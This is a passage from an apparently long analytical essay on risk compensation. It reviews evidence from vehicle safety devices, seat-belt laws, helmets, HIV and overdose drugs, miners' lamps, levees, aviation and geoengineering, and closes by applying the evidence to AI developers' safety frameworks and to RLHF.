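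These results would also fit people who offset only part of a safety gain, whereas the strict theory requires them to offset all of it. US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards account for most of the fall. Wilde's supporters can reply that the level of risk people aim for must have fallen. But nobody can observe that level separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so the same reply could explain any result. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams wrote in 1998 that studies had repeatedly refuted Wilde's hypothesis.

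### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes prevent skidding, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (1994) compared taxis from one Munich company that were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes and the others had ordinary ones. Because the company had bought the cars, the comparison avoided much of the usual problem that careful people choose safer vehicles.

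Over three years the fleet had 747 accidents. The accident rate was slightly higher for the taxis with anti-lock brakes, though the difference could easily have been chance. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, recorded sharper turns, less accurate lane-keeping and more near misses in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. Drivers therefore offset about 100 percent of the safety gain, and the researchers observed the behaviour that produced the offset, which is rare in this literature.

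In the fourth year the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents dropped sharply, with no difference between the two kinds of taxi. Wilde took this as support for his theory. It also fits the simpler point about insurance that people take more care when they bear more of the loss.

Results for private cars are similar but harder to interpret. Burton and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems*, reported that cars with anti-lock brakes had 18 percent fewer crashes with other vehicles but 35 percent more in which the car ran off the road. Some of the drivers who ran off the road may have been going too fast because they trusted the brakes. Others may just have used the brakes badly, for instance by swerving during an emergency stop in a car that could now be steered while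 braking hard.

### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times from 1984, so researchers could compare states with and without them. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on belt use and traffic deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

Simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading, because people are more likely to wear a belt where driving is dangerous. In the raw data, higher belt use is associated with more deaths both inside and outside cars, which some earlier researchers took as evidence of compensation. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the increases in belt use that the laws caused. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that let police fine only drivers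 they had stopped for something else.

Cohen and Einav found that a 10 percent increase in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 1.3 percent. If belts made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have died, since belts don't protect them, but their deaths didn't change significantly. This estimate is imprecise, and the upper end of its 95 percent range is a rise of about 2 percent for the same increase in belt use. Even that rise would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved, because about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside them.

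The laws still saved fewer lives than the government had expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Those numbers give an offset of between 46 and 73 percent, but the offset formula gives the same result whether drivers changed their behaviour or the official estimate was too high. The second explanation is more likely, since there was little sign that anyone drove differently.

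*Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared drivers in Newfoundland, where enforcement of a belt law raised use from 16 to 77 percent, with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no law and where use hardly changed. The study measured speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways. However, *Seat-belt wearing and driving behavior* (Janssen, 1994) found that people drove a test car faster when they wore a belt. Individual drivers may therefore respond a little, but not enough for the effect to be visible on the roads.

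### Airbags

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, before airbags became compulsory. In the sample, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both. To separate the effect of the device from the effect of who buys it, the researchers used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. They found that neither device significantly reduced collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips.

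The data can't support such a firm conclusion. Only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The researchers estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. Compared with a forecast reduction of 40 percent, the highest they mention, the offset is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −70 to 170 percent. They also cite an official forecast of 20 percent fewer injuries, which would make the offset zero. They did not measure how people drove.

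Two of the three, Maheshri and Winston, have since become severe critics of the field. They argue that crash tests leave out the driver's reaction and that police reports leave out the accidents that a safety device prevented. They also doubt that researchers can find a factor that affects whether drivers get a device but is unrelated to their attitude to risk. That seems to count against their own earlier study, because someone who has already owned a car with an airbag may well be cautious. They have more confidence in comparing state-level data when a law changes in some states but not others, as Cohen and Einav did, though this method can answer only a narrow range of questions.

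### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to leave its intended path. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) combined 23 studies. Crashes the system is meant to prevent, such as rollovers and cars running off the road, fell by between 38 and 75 percent, and all police-reported crashes fell by 17 or 18 percent. If drivers compensated by taking more risks, they offset only part of the safety gain.

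A Canadian study found a 41 percent reduction in the crashes that stability control could affect. These were only 24 percent of all crashes, so the total fell by about 10 percent. The smaller overall reduction isn't itself a sign that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

However, the usual method could hide some compensation. Researchers rarely know how far each car has travelled, so most of them use rear-end crashes to estimate how much cars with and without stability control are driven. Suppose cars without it have 100 skidding crashes and 100 rear-end crashes, while the same number of cars with it, driven the same distance, have 60 and 100. The method correctly gives a 40 percent reduction in skidding crashes. If drivers with stability control also follow other cars more closely and have 120 rear-end crashes, researchers using this method would attribute the extra crashes to more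 driving and calculate a 50 percent reduction. The device would appear more effective even though closer following had raised total crashes from 160 to 180. Counting only the cars that were hit from behind would reduce the problem, but many of the studies don't specify which cars were counted.

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn reasoned that if drivers slowly became more careless, later studies should find smaller benefits. Later studies did, but the decline was slight, and the same pattern would appear if the first buyers had been unusually careful. They call the evidence for either explanation very weak. They also find it peculiar that stability control appears to work so well when anti-lock brakes, a very similar system, appear to do so little, and note that nobody has investigated why. One possible explanation is that drivers can take advantage of better brakes every day by braking later, whereas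 stability control acts only when the car is already going out of control, which few drivers would choose.

### Motor racing and skydiving

Racing drivers gain much more from a little extra speed than commuters do, so they have more reason to compensate. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers seem to have become more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties the same, which means drivers offset about 100 percent of the safety gain. The response was larger when the analysis was limited to changes in a driver's chance of surviving a crash.

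*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found a similar reaction in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. But more reckless driving need not offset much of the safety gain. In *"Rubbin' is Racin'"*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the head and neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001. Accidents became more common, which on its own would have made the restraint look like a failure, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. Drivers kept most of the protection because the restraint was so effective in crashes.

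Skydiving may be another case of a large offset. Parachutes have become far more reliable, and many skydivers carry a device that opens the reserve parachute if they fail to. Yet the death rate among participants has stayed roughly constant, largely because more of them use high-performance parachutes, which fly much faster and cause more deaths on landing. Many skydivers are attracted by the speed. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the shift to these parachutes was caused by safer equipment.

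### Bicycle helmets

Most studies don't find that cyclists ride more dangerously when they wear helmets, though opponents of compulsory helmets often argue that they do. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen didn't support the argument, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same British laboratory, supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely, for example by drinking less or committing fewer traffic violations.

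Most of these studies are weak tests, because people who choose to wear helmets may be more careful anyway. Four didn't measure behaviour on a bicycle. One of these, from the British laboratory, measured how far people would inflate a balloon on a computer screen. The other supportive study found that drivers left less room when overtaking a cyclist who wore a helmet, by about 8.5 centimetres out of more than a metre. That would be a reaction by drivers, not the cyclist. Olivier, who co-wrote the review, had earlier re-analysed the data and found that the effect disappeared when he looked only at whether drivers left at least a metre.

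Only three studies measured the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none supported risk compensation. In one, regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without a helmet, while people who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed with or without one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reject this as evidence of risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that anyone speeds up when they put one on. Their reasoning is sound, but one would also expect this result if cyclists speed up gradually over months of wearing a helmet, which a short experiment with new wearers could not detect.

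After New South Wales made helmets compulsory for cyclists, helmet use among those aged 16 and over rose from 25 percent in 1990 to 77 percent in 1991, and compliance with traffic rules improved slightly. Risk compensation may affect where people cycle more than how they cycle. Among cyclists in the state who had collided with motor vehicles, those wearing helmets were less likely to have been drinking or to have disobeyed traffic controls, but more likely to have been on faster roads and outside a bicycle lane.

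### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. A placebo trial is a poor test of risk compensation because participants don't know whether they have any protection. In the PROUD trial, participants knew which group they were in. McCormack and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men in England to receive PrEP either immediately or a year later.

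Three men in the first group caught HIV during the year, compared with 20 in the second, and the first group's infection rate was 86 percent lower. This figure already includes the effect of any change in behaviour. Even if PrEP would have prevented every infection had behaviour stayed the same, riskier behaviour offset at most 14 percent of the benefit, and missed doses could account for some of that. Other sexually transmitted infections, which PrEP doesn't prevent, were about equally common in the two groups.

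Studies of wider PrEP use show larger changes in behaviour. *Association of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis With Incidence of Sexually Transmitted Infections* (Traeger and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,378 Australian users before and after they joined a PrEP programme. Diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections rose by 41 percent. Much of the rise was due to more testing, but a 12 percent increase remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Holt and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney as PrEP use rose from 2 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2017. The share who consistently used condoms with casual partners fell from 46 to 31 percent.

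The results of the trial and the population studies may differ because habits change further once a drug becomes familiar, including among people who don't take it. A comparison over time can also reflect a rise in infections that began for other reasons. Even so, Grulich and colleagues (2018) reported that HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in New South Wales fell by 25 percent in the year after a large PrEP programme began. Any compensation offset little of the protection against HIV, and its main harm was probably in infections that the drug doesn't prevent.

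### Drugs that reverse an overdose

Naloxone can save someone who has overdosed on opioids if another person gives it in time. US states have passed laws to make it easier to obtain. Economists have used the different dates of these laws to study their effects, much as they did with seat-belt laws, and have reached opposite conclusions.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, found that naloxone access laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts and, on average, did not reduce deaths. Despite its title, the paper mostly describes risk compensation. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 percent, which would mean the laws backfired there. Rees and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that the laws reduced opioid deaths by about 10 percent, with little evidence of more drug use. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019)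 found that fatal overdoses fell by more than a quarter where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, but that weaker laws had no clear effect.

The disagreement is partly about what the laws did, since drug users have nothing to respond to if few pharmacies act on a law. The laws also arrived as fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through some states faster than others, so it is hard to estimate how many people would have died without them. Peltzman's study had the same weakness. Emergency visits are also hard to interpret, because someone saved by naloxone may go to hospital instead of dying at home. Tse and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of people given naloxone and found no evidence that they went on to use more drugs. The case for a large offset is therefore doubtful, but nobody has a reliable figure.

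### When the offset is large

People have to notice a protection before they can respond to it by taking more risks. Taxi drivers could feel their new brakes working, but drivers may not notice stability control for years. Noticing isn't enough, though, because people who take PrEP or wear a seat belt know they are protected and don't necessarily take more risks.

Whether extra risk brings a reward seems to matter more. A racing driver can win by going faster, and a taxi driver can fit in more fares. A cyclist gets little from riding through a red light and, on most journeys, can't go much faster. AI developers in a race gain a good deal from extra risk, so the small offsets for cyclists and seat-belt wearers are probably a poor guide to how developers will behave.

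People also adjust to safety measures at different speeds. A driver can follow the next car more closely on the day he gets better brakes, but a community takes longer to change its habits with condoms. Short studies will therefore catch quick reactions but miss much of the slower ones. Sweden's experience suggests that even drivers can take weeks to years to adjust.

The offset also depends heavily on how strong the protection is, for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose people respond to a safety measure by taking 10 percent more risk, and harm rises in proportion. If the measure would have cut harm by 17 percent, as engineers expected of the American car standards, the extra risk offsets 49 percent of the expected gain. If it would have cut harm by half, the offset is 10 percent, and if by 90 percent, only about 1 percent. A small increase in risk can cancel a weak protection, but people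 would have to take ten times as much risk to cancel one that removes 90 percent of the harm.

The table sets out the estimates. Several are rough conversions from results that the researchers reported in other ways, and they measure different harms.

| Case | Design | Estimated offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US car safety standards, Peltzman's 1975 study | Actual deaths compared with a prediction from earlier years | About 100% |
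| US car safety standards, later studies | New estimates by Garbacz and by Crandall and Graham | From about zero to a modest share |
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Otherwise identical taxis in one fleet over three years | About 100% |
| Seat-belt laws, Cohen and Einav | State data, 1983–97, using changes in the law | No significant sign of reckless driving; 46–73% if the official forecast was right |
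| Airbags, Winston and colleagues | 1,307 drivers over five years | 50% against a 40% forecast, with a range from −70% to 170%; zero against a 20% forecast |
| Stability control, af Wåhlberg and Dorn | Meta-analysis of 23 studies | Less than 100%; no reliable figure |
| Formula One, 1963–73 | Driver casualties as cars became safer | About 100% |
| NASCAR head and neck restraint | Before and after the 2001 rule | Small for serious driver injuries, although accidents rose |
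| Bicycle helmets, Esmaeilikia and colleagues | Review of 23 studies | No sign of one in 18 studies |
| PrEP, HIV infections | Randomised trial without a placebo | 14% at most, on the central estimate |
| Naloxone access laws | Comparisons of US states | Disputed, from little or none to above 100% in the Midwest |

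## How firms and governments have responded to safer technology

When a mine owner buys safer lamps or a government builds a flood wall, one decision changes the danger to thousands of people, many of whom have no say in it. The same is largely true when an AI company releases a model. A driver with better brakes, by contrast, decides only how to drive their own car. Organisations can also use a safety gain in ways that individuals can't, such as opening a mine that used to be too dangerous to work.

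### The miners' safety lamp

Coal seams give off methane (miners called it firedamp), which a naked flame can ignite. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys in 1812. A local society later asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help, and in 1815 he began designing lamps that would not set off the gas. His final version surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which cools burning gas so the flame can't spread outside the lamp. George Stephenson, a colliery engineer, developed a similar lamp around the same time.

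*Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) quotes a June 1816 letter to Davy from John Buddle, who managed several collieries in the region. Buddle was already using the lamp in all his gassy pits. He also praised it for prolonging the country's supply of coal, so at least one manager saw early on that the lamp would let owners mine coal they would otherwise have left in the ground.

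Thirteen years later, Buddle told the House of Lords that he thought the lamp had reduced explosions. But he estimated that the loss of life had stayed about the same over 34 years, not quite half of them with the lamp (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, 1829). He attributed this to owners now working much more dangerous mines, which they could not have worked without the lamp.

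A House of Commons committee put numbers on this in 1835. According to *Coal Mines Inspection*, a history of the subject, the committee counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, an increase of 20 percent. It attributed the increase to higher output, which meant more extensive workings, and to new seams that contained more gas. (The same history reports Buddle as having told the Lords that deaths had risen, which is stronger than what he said.)

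The committee's figures, which suggest that the lamp backfired, are poor. The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate information, and many counties sent no returns. Coroners also rarely held inquests on miners before 1814, and owners had discouraged any inquiry. Inquests then became much more common, so the earlier count probably falls further short of the true total than the later one, which makes the lamp look worse than it was.

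Output matters too, because the industry was growing before anyone had a safety lamp. British coal production rose from about 10 million tons in 1800 to 15 million in 1816. If, even without the lamp, output had been 50 percent higher in the second period than in the first and deaths had risen in proportion, there would have been about 670 deaths. The actual 538 is 20 percent lower. If the lamp could have halved deaths with the owners' behaviour unchanged, the offset was about 60 percent, not more than 100. Nobody knows the right values for this calculation, but under plausible ones the lamp may have partly succeeded rather than backfired.

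Historians who measure deaths against output judge the lamps more favourably. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, finds that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until 1815 and then fell just as steeply. He also agrees with Buddle that the lamps let owners reach deeper seams. History Today's *Davy's lamp described* makes the stronger claim that the number of explosions fell.

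A steep fall in deaths per ton is hard to reconcile with the committee's figures. If deaths rose by 20 percent while deaths per ton halved, output must have grown to 2.4 times its earlier level. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Davy became involved because of a run of terrible accidents, and deaths would probably have fallen from such a peak anyway. Deaths per ton can also fall without any miner being safer, if each miner digs more coal.

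Some of the deaths after 1815 may have been due less to risk compensation than to the Davy lamp itself. Davy warned users that a strong draught could blow the flame against the gauze and heat it enough to cause an explosion. Grace's Guide reprints an account of tests for the 1835 committee, in which one expert called the lamp "decidedly unsafe" in a current of explosive gas. Owners who sent men into gassy seams with it were relying on more protection than it gave. A later committee, in 1852, concluded that owners had also neglected ventilation because they trusted the lamp, so one precaution had crowded out another that was probably better.

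Owners could lose money in an explosion. Buddle told the Lords that sinking a single pit could cost more than £30,000 and that nobody would insure a colliery. But it was the miners who died, and the law often left their families with nothing. After an explosion killed 95 men and boys at Haswell colliery in 1844, the inquest ruled it an accident, which freed the owners from paying compensation. The government had sent two scientists, Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell, to assist the coroner. They recommended conduits to draw off the gas, but the expense caused a political row and nothing came of the proposal.

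Coal mining's later safety record is much better. Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that European coal output grew sevenfold in that half-century, while a miner's risk of dying in an accident fell by 50 to 75 percent everywhere but Prussia. In France, the number of miners grew by two thirds between 1885 and about 1900, but annual deaths stayed about the same, and deaths from firedamp fell by three quarters. Murray and Silvestre attribute much of the improvement to better lamps and ventilation. The first lamps worked only in still air, so mines that installed powerful fans needed new lamps. Governments paid for commissions and research stations to test them, and Belgium made a safer lamp compulsory in 1851.

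### Levees and building on floodplains

A levee is an embankment that usually keeps a river off the land beside it, which makes that land more attractive to build on. When a flood eventually rises over the levee or breaks through it, there is more to destroy. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared housing development in American areas before and after they gained a levee with that in areas without one. New levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50 percent, and the effect lasted for decades, though it weakened over time.

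Even if a levee leads to much more building, the extra houses may offset little of its benefit. Suppose a floodplain has 1,000 houses and would gain another 1,000 over the next few decades without a levee. A flood comes once in ten years on average and does $100,000 of damage to each house, so expected damage would be $20 million a year by the end of the period. A levee that stops nine floods out of ten would cut this to $2 million if it didn't affect building. If 1,500 new houses went up instead of 1,000, expected damage would be $2.5 million, and the extra houses would offset about 3 percent of the reduction. Each flood that got through would do $250 million of damage instead of $200 million.

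If the levee were lower and stopped only one flood in five, the same extra building would bring expected damage to $20 million a year. That is the same as with no levee, so the offset would be 100 percent. People may well build just as much behind the lower levee, since they would still see dry land in most years.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, looked for the same effect across the United States, using data on thousands of levee systems and about 70 years of land use. On average, after a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more on the land it protected than in the surrounding county, though in some counties growth slowed. The effect also weakened over time, and the researchers suggest that floodplain laws and regulations may have reversed it. If they are right, a government can keep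 most of a levee's benefit by limiting what people build behind it.

A levee can also make a flood worse without changing anybody's behaviour. *Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them* (2016) and UC Davis's account, *Behind the Levee*, describe a study of the Sny levee system on the Mississippi. The system prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind it, and 22 percent of the commercial buildings, face a higher risk of flood damage than they would without it, because a breach is so destructive. The levee also pushes water onto neighbouring areas, adding as much as eight feet to floods in Hannibal, Missouri. These harms are direct effects of the levee and not part of the offset.

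The people who decide to build behind levees often don't bear the losses from floods. In CapRadio's *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (2016), Nicholas Pinter of UC Davis said that developers had taken the profits from building behind levees in the Natomas area of Sacramento, while residents and taxpayers bore the long-term risk. He thinks levees make sense where they protect existing dense development, such as the city's downtown. American insurance rules can add to the problem. Once authorities certify a levee, the land behind it can be removed from the official floodplain, and homeowners there no longer have to buy flood insurance.

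Governments have trouble keeping people off floodplains because they can't credibly refuse to protect those who have already moved in. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used this example in 1977. A government might prefer that nobody live on a floodplain, but people build houses there because they know it will build flood defences once they do. A bank that is too big to fail similarly expects the government to rescue it.

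*Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) simulates levee building with a model fitted to decades of American data following the Flood Control Act of 1936. In the simulation, a government that could commit in advance would build levees and then let them gradually decay, to avoid drawing more people onto the floodplain. A government that couldn't commit would build a much larger system, and three to four times as many people would move there. In the measured data, house prices rose on protected land, but population density rose or fell depending on the method. This is weaker evidence that levees attract people than Georgic and Klaiber's housing result is that levees attract building.

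### Commercial aviation

Airlines have used safer aircraft to fly far more people, and total deaths have still fallen. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell by a factor of 39, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Airlines carried roughly 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. At Barnett and Reig Torra's death rates, about 890 passengers would be expected to die in a year like 1970 and 330 in a year like 2019. Individual years vary widely around these averages, with airliner accidents killing more than 2,000 people in 1972 and fewer than 100 in 2017.

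Cheaper tickets and rising incomes account for much of the growth in flying, but even if greater safety had caused all of it, the extra flying would have offset only 35 percent of the reduction in deaths. With traffic unchanged, the lower risk would have reduced annual deaths from 890 to about 23. The actual fall, to 330, was 65 percent of that reduction. This estimate leaves out any risks that airlines took on each flight because aircraft had improved, since the later death rate already includes them.

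Airlines took some new risks as jet engines became more reliable, and regulators decided how far they could go. For decades, American rules had kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport in case an engine failed. More reliable engines made that limit look wasteful, and airlines wanted to cross the Atlantic with two engines instead of three or four. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. Permission depended on the record of the aircraft and engine and on the airline's maintenance. This was risk compensation, but it happened in steps, and an airline had to show that the safety gain was real before taking advantage of it.

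Specialists credit independent accident investigation more often than any other institution for making flying safer. Under an international agreement dating from 1951, investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish their findings, and regulators can require every airline to adopt the remedy. In the 1970s the United States required equipment that warns pilots when they are approaching the ground, and by the early 1990s it also required systems to prevent mid-air collisions. Since 1976 American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, so the industry can learn from events in which nobody died.

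A compulsory standard also changes the competition between firms. An airline that bought a warning system on its own would have an expense its rivals did not, but when all of them have to buy it, none is put at a disadvantage. A common rule plays the same role in Gan's model of racing AI labs.

Safety regulation can fail when regulators come to trust a manufacturer too much. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world didn't ground it after the first crash but did so within days of the second, so the error lasted months rather than decades.

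Trammell suggested that aviation had long ago passed the stage at which more safety leads to more deaths. These figures fit that view, although they can't show that the earlier part of his curve existed. They also owe much to rules that blocked many of the ways airlines could have saved money on safety.

### Solar geoengineering

Unlike the safer technologies in these cases, which already existed, solar geoengineering is mostly still an idea. It would cool the planet, perhaps by using aircraft to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some worry that research alone will weaken efforts to cut emissions, because governments and voters will expect a cheap remedy later. This is the closest parallel to the worry about AI safety research, which might also encourage people to go faster because they expect a solution that doesn't exist yet.

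Particles sprayed for geoengineering would fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide would stay for centuries. A government that cut emissions less because of geoengineering would have to keep spraying, and if it stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly.

Researchers have tested the public's reaction many times, and most have found little sign of the feared effect. The table gives five experiments.

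| Experiment | Participants | Effect of learning about geoengineering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kahan and colleagues, 2015 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in England | Slightly more concern about climate change |
| Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016 | More than 650 in Germany | More effort to offset emissions |
| Raimi and colleagues, 2019 | A sample of Americans | Less support for cutting emissions under some descriptions |
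| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024 | 2,284 in the United States | No significant effect |
| Merk and Wagner, 2024 | About 340,000 Facebook users | Little or no effect |

The German experiment, *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, measured people's actions rather than their statements. People who had learned about the technique did more to reduce emissions than those who hadn't, apparently because it frightened them to think climate change was bad enough for scientists to seriously consider spraying aerosols into the sky. An alarming safety measure may therefore have a negative offset, meaning that it leads people to take more care rather than less.

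In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a stricter test, in which they registered their predictions in advance and participants could donate money they had earned to climate charities. Information about geoengineering made no significant difference to donations, clicks on petitions, or support for a carbon tax. The researchers also tested for an effect of a meaningful size and concluded that the data ruled one out, though an effect too small to detect remains possible.

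*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, by Raimi and colleagues, found that people worried less about climate change and supported emissions cuts less when geoengineering was presented as a major solution. Presenting it as a disaster also reduced support, but describing it as a small part of the answer reduced it less. The way researchers and companies advertise a safety advance may therefore affect people's reactions as much as the advance itself.

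These experiments are reassuring about ordinary people who have just read a short text, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A participant who keeps their money gains only a few dollars, while a government that postpones a carbon tax pleases powerful industries and leaves most of the consequences to its successors. Politicians can also use the argument without expecting it to persuade voters. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, promoted geoengineering as a cheap alternative to a bill that would have limited American emissions.

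Carbon removal, the extraction of carbon dioxide from the air, is a more worrying precedent. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016) that the scenarios governments used to plan their climate policy already depended on removing huge amounts of carbon later in the century, with technology that hardly existed. Assumptions in economic models made slower emissions cuts look compatible with ambitious targets, without any voter having to become complacent.

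In *The Tuvalu Syndrome* (2012), Adam Millard-Ball showed that the threat of geoengineering could also speed up emissions cuts. If one country credibly threatened to start geoengineering alone, others could respond by cutting their emissions faster, to remove its reason for doing so. This works only if the others fear the side effects of geoengineering more than the cost of the cuts.

Fear of moral hazard can itself do harm. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game about preventing a climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, chose whether to use geoengineering, and the others chose how much to pay towards cutting emissions. The others kept paying when the policymaker used geoengineering, but policymakers tended not to use it because they expected the payments to stop, and the groups ended up worse off. A researcher who withholds a safety technique for fear of how companies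 will react can make the same mistake.

In *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), the US National Academies took seriously the risk that research on solar geoengineering could weaken efforts to cut emissions. They recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years, which would remain a minor part of climate research. Britain's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million in 2025, including money for small outdoor experiments, while Tennessee and Florida have banned solar geoengineering. These responses don't yet show whether research changes what governments do about emissions.

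### Losses, limits and feedback

The cases differ in who bears the loss, whether anyone limits how a safety gain is used, and how quickly failures come to light.

| Case | Who bears the loss | Limits on using the safety gain | How quickly failures appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety lamp, before 1850 | Mostly miners, though owners could lose a pit | Almost none | At once, but with poor records and few inquiries |
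| Levees | Residents, neighbours and taxpayers | Building rules, often weak or late | Often after decades |
| Commercial aviation | Passengers and crew, with heavy costs for airlines and manufacturers | Certification, route limits and compulsory equipment | Within days, followed by a public investigation |
| Solar geoengineering | People everywhere, including future generations | Some bans, but no global rule | Possibly after decades |

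Passengers die in plane crashes just as miners died in mining accidents, but passengers can choose another airline or stay at home, and a crash can cost the manufacturer billions. A miner in 1830 usually had little choice of work, and his death might cost the owner nothing. Most people affected by an AI disaster would be no better placed than the miner, because they could be harmed without working for the company or using its products.

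It is hard to say which of the three factors matters most, since aviation has an advantage on all of them. Mining provides a partial test, because miners' risk fell after 1850 even though they still bore most of the loss. By then governments had begun to inspect mines, record deaths and test lamps. Murray and Silvestre stress the technology more than the regulations, but the two are hard to separate because public testing helped show which lamps worked.

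The lamp also shows that people may not learn much from a visible failure. An explosion that killed 90 people was impossible to miss, but owners resisted inquests and continued to rely on a lamp with a known fault. Airlines kept more of their safety gains partly because investigators could examine the wreckage and regulators could act on the findings.

Levees are a better comparison for an AI failure that stays hidden. Each year without a flood makes the land behind a levee look safer, and people build more houses there, but those years provide little evidence about a flood large enough to breach the levee. Similarly, a model with a serious flaw that rarely causes failures could run for years while hospitals and businesses came to depend on it. Limits on deployment would have to be in place before the first failure, while the model's record still looked good.

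## What AI developers and governments have done as safeguards improved

AI developers have set some limits on themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, which lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model would need. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Most of what these policies contain is voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own policy.

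These frameworks make risk compensation harder to identify. A release or a relaxed precaution is evidence of risk compensation only if it would not have happened without the safety advance. But under a framework, a company can release a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough, so releases follow safeguards by design. Suppose a model would cause 20 units of harm a year without safeguards, and a company's framework allows release below 1. If a new filter cuts the expected harm to 0.8, the company releases the model, and harm rises from zero to 0.8. The benefits to users may well outweigh that harm. But outsiders have to trust that the company considered their losses when it set the limit and that its estimate of 0.8 is right.

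Two other reasons can nearly always explain a model's release: a rival is about to release one, or the model is finished and customers want it. The best evidence for risk compensation would be a developer that holds a model back, says in advance which safeguard it is waiting for, and releases the model once that safeguard is ready. If the developer got the safeguard and still held the model back, that would count against the hypothesis. When a precaution is dropped without any improvement in safety, the cause must be something other than risk compensation, most often competition.

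### Human feedback and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers had been able to use an earlier model, GPT-3, for two years, but it often ignored what people asked for and could easily produce abusive text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made later models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. ChatGPT became so popular that it set off a rush of investment in AI.

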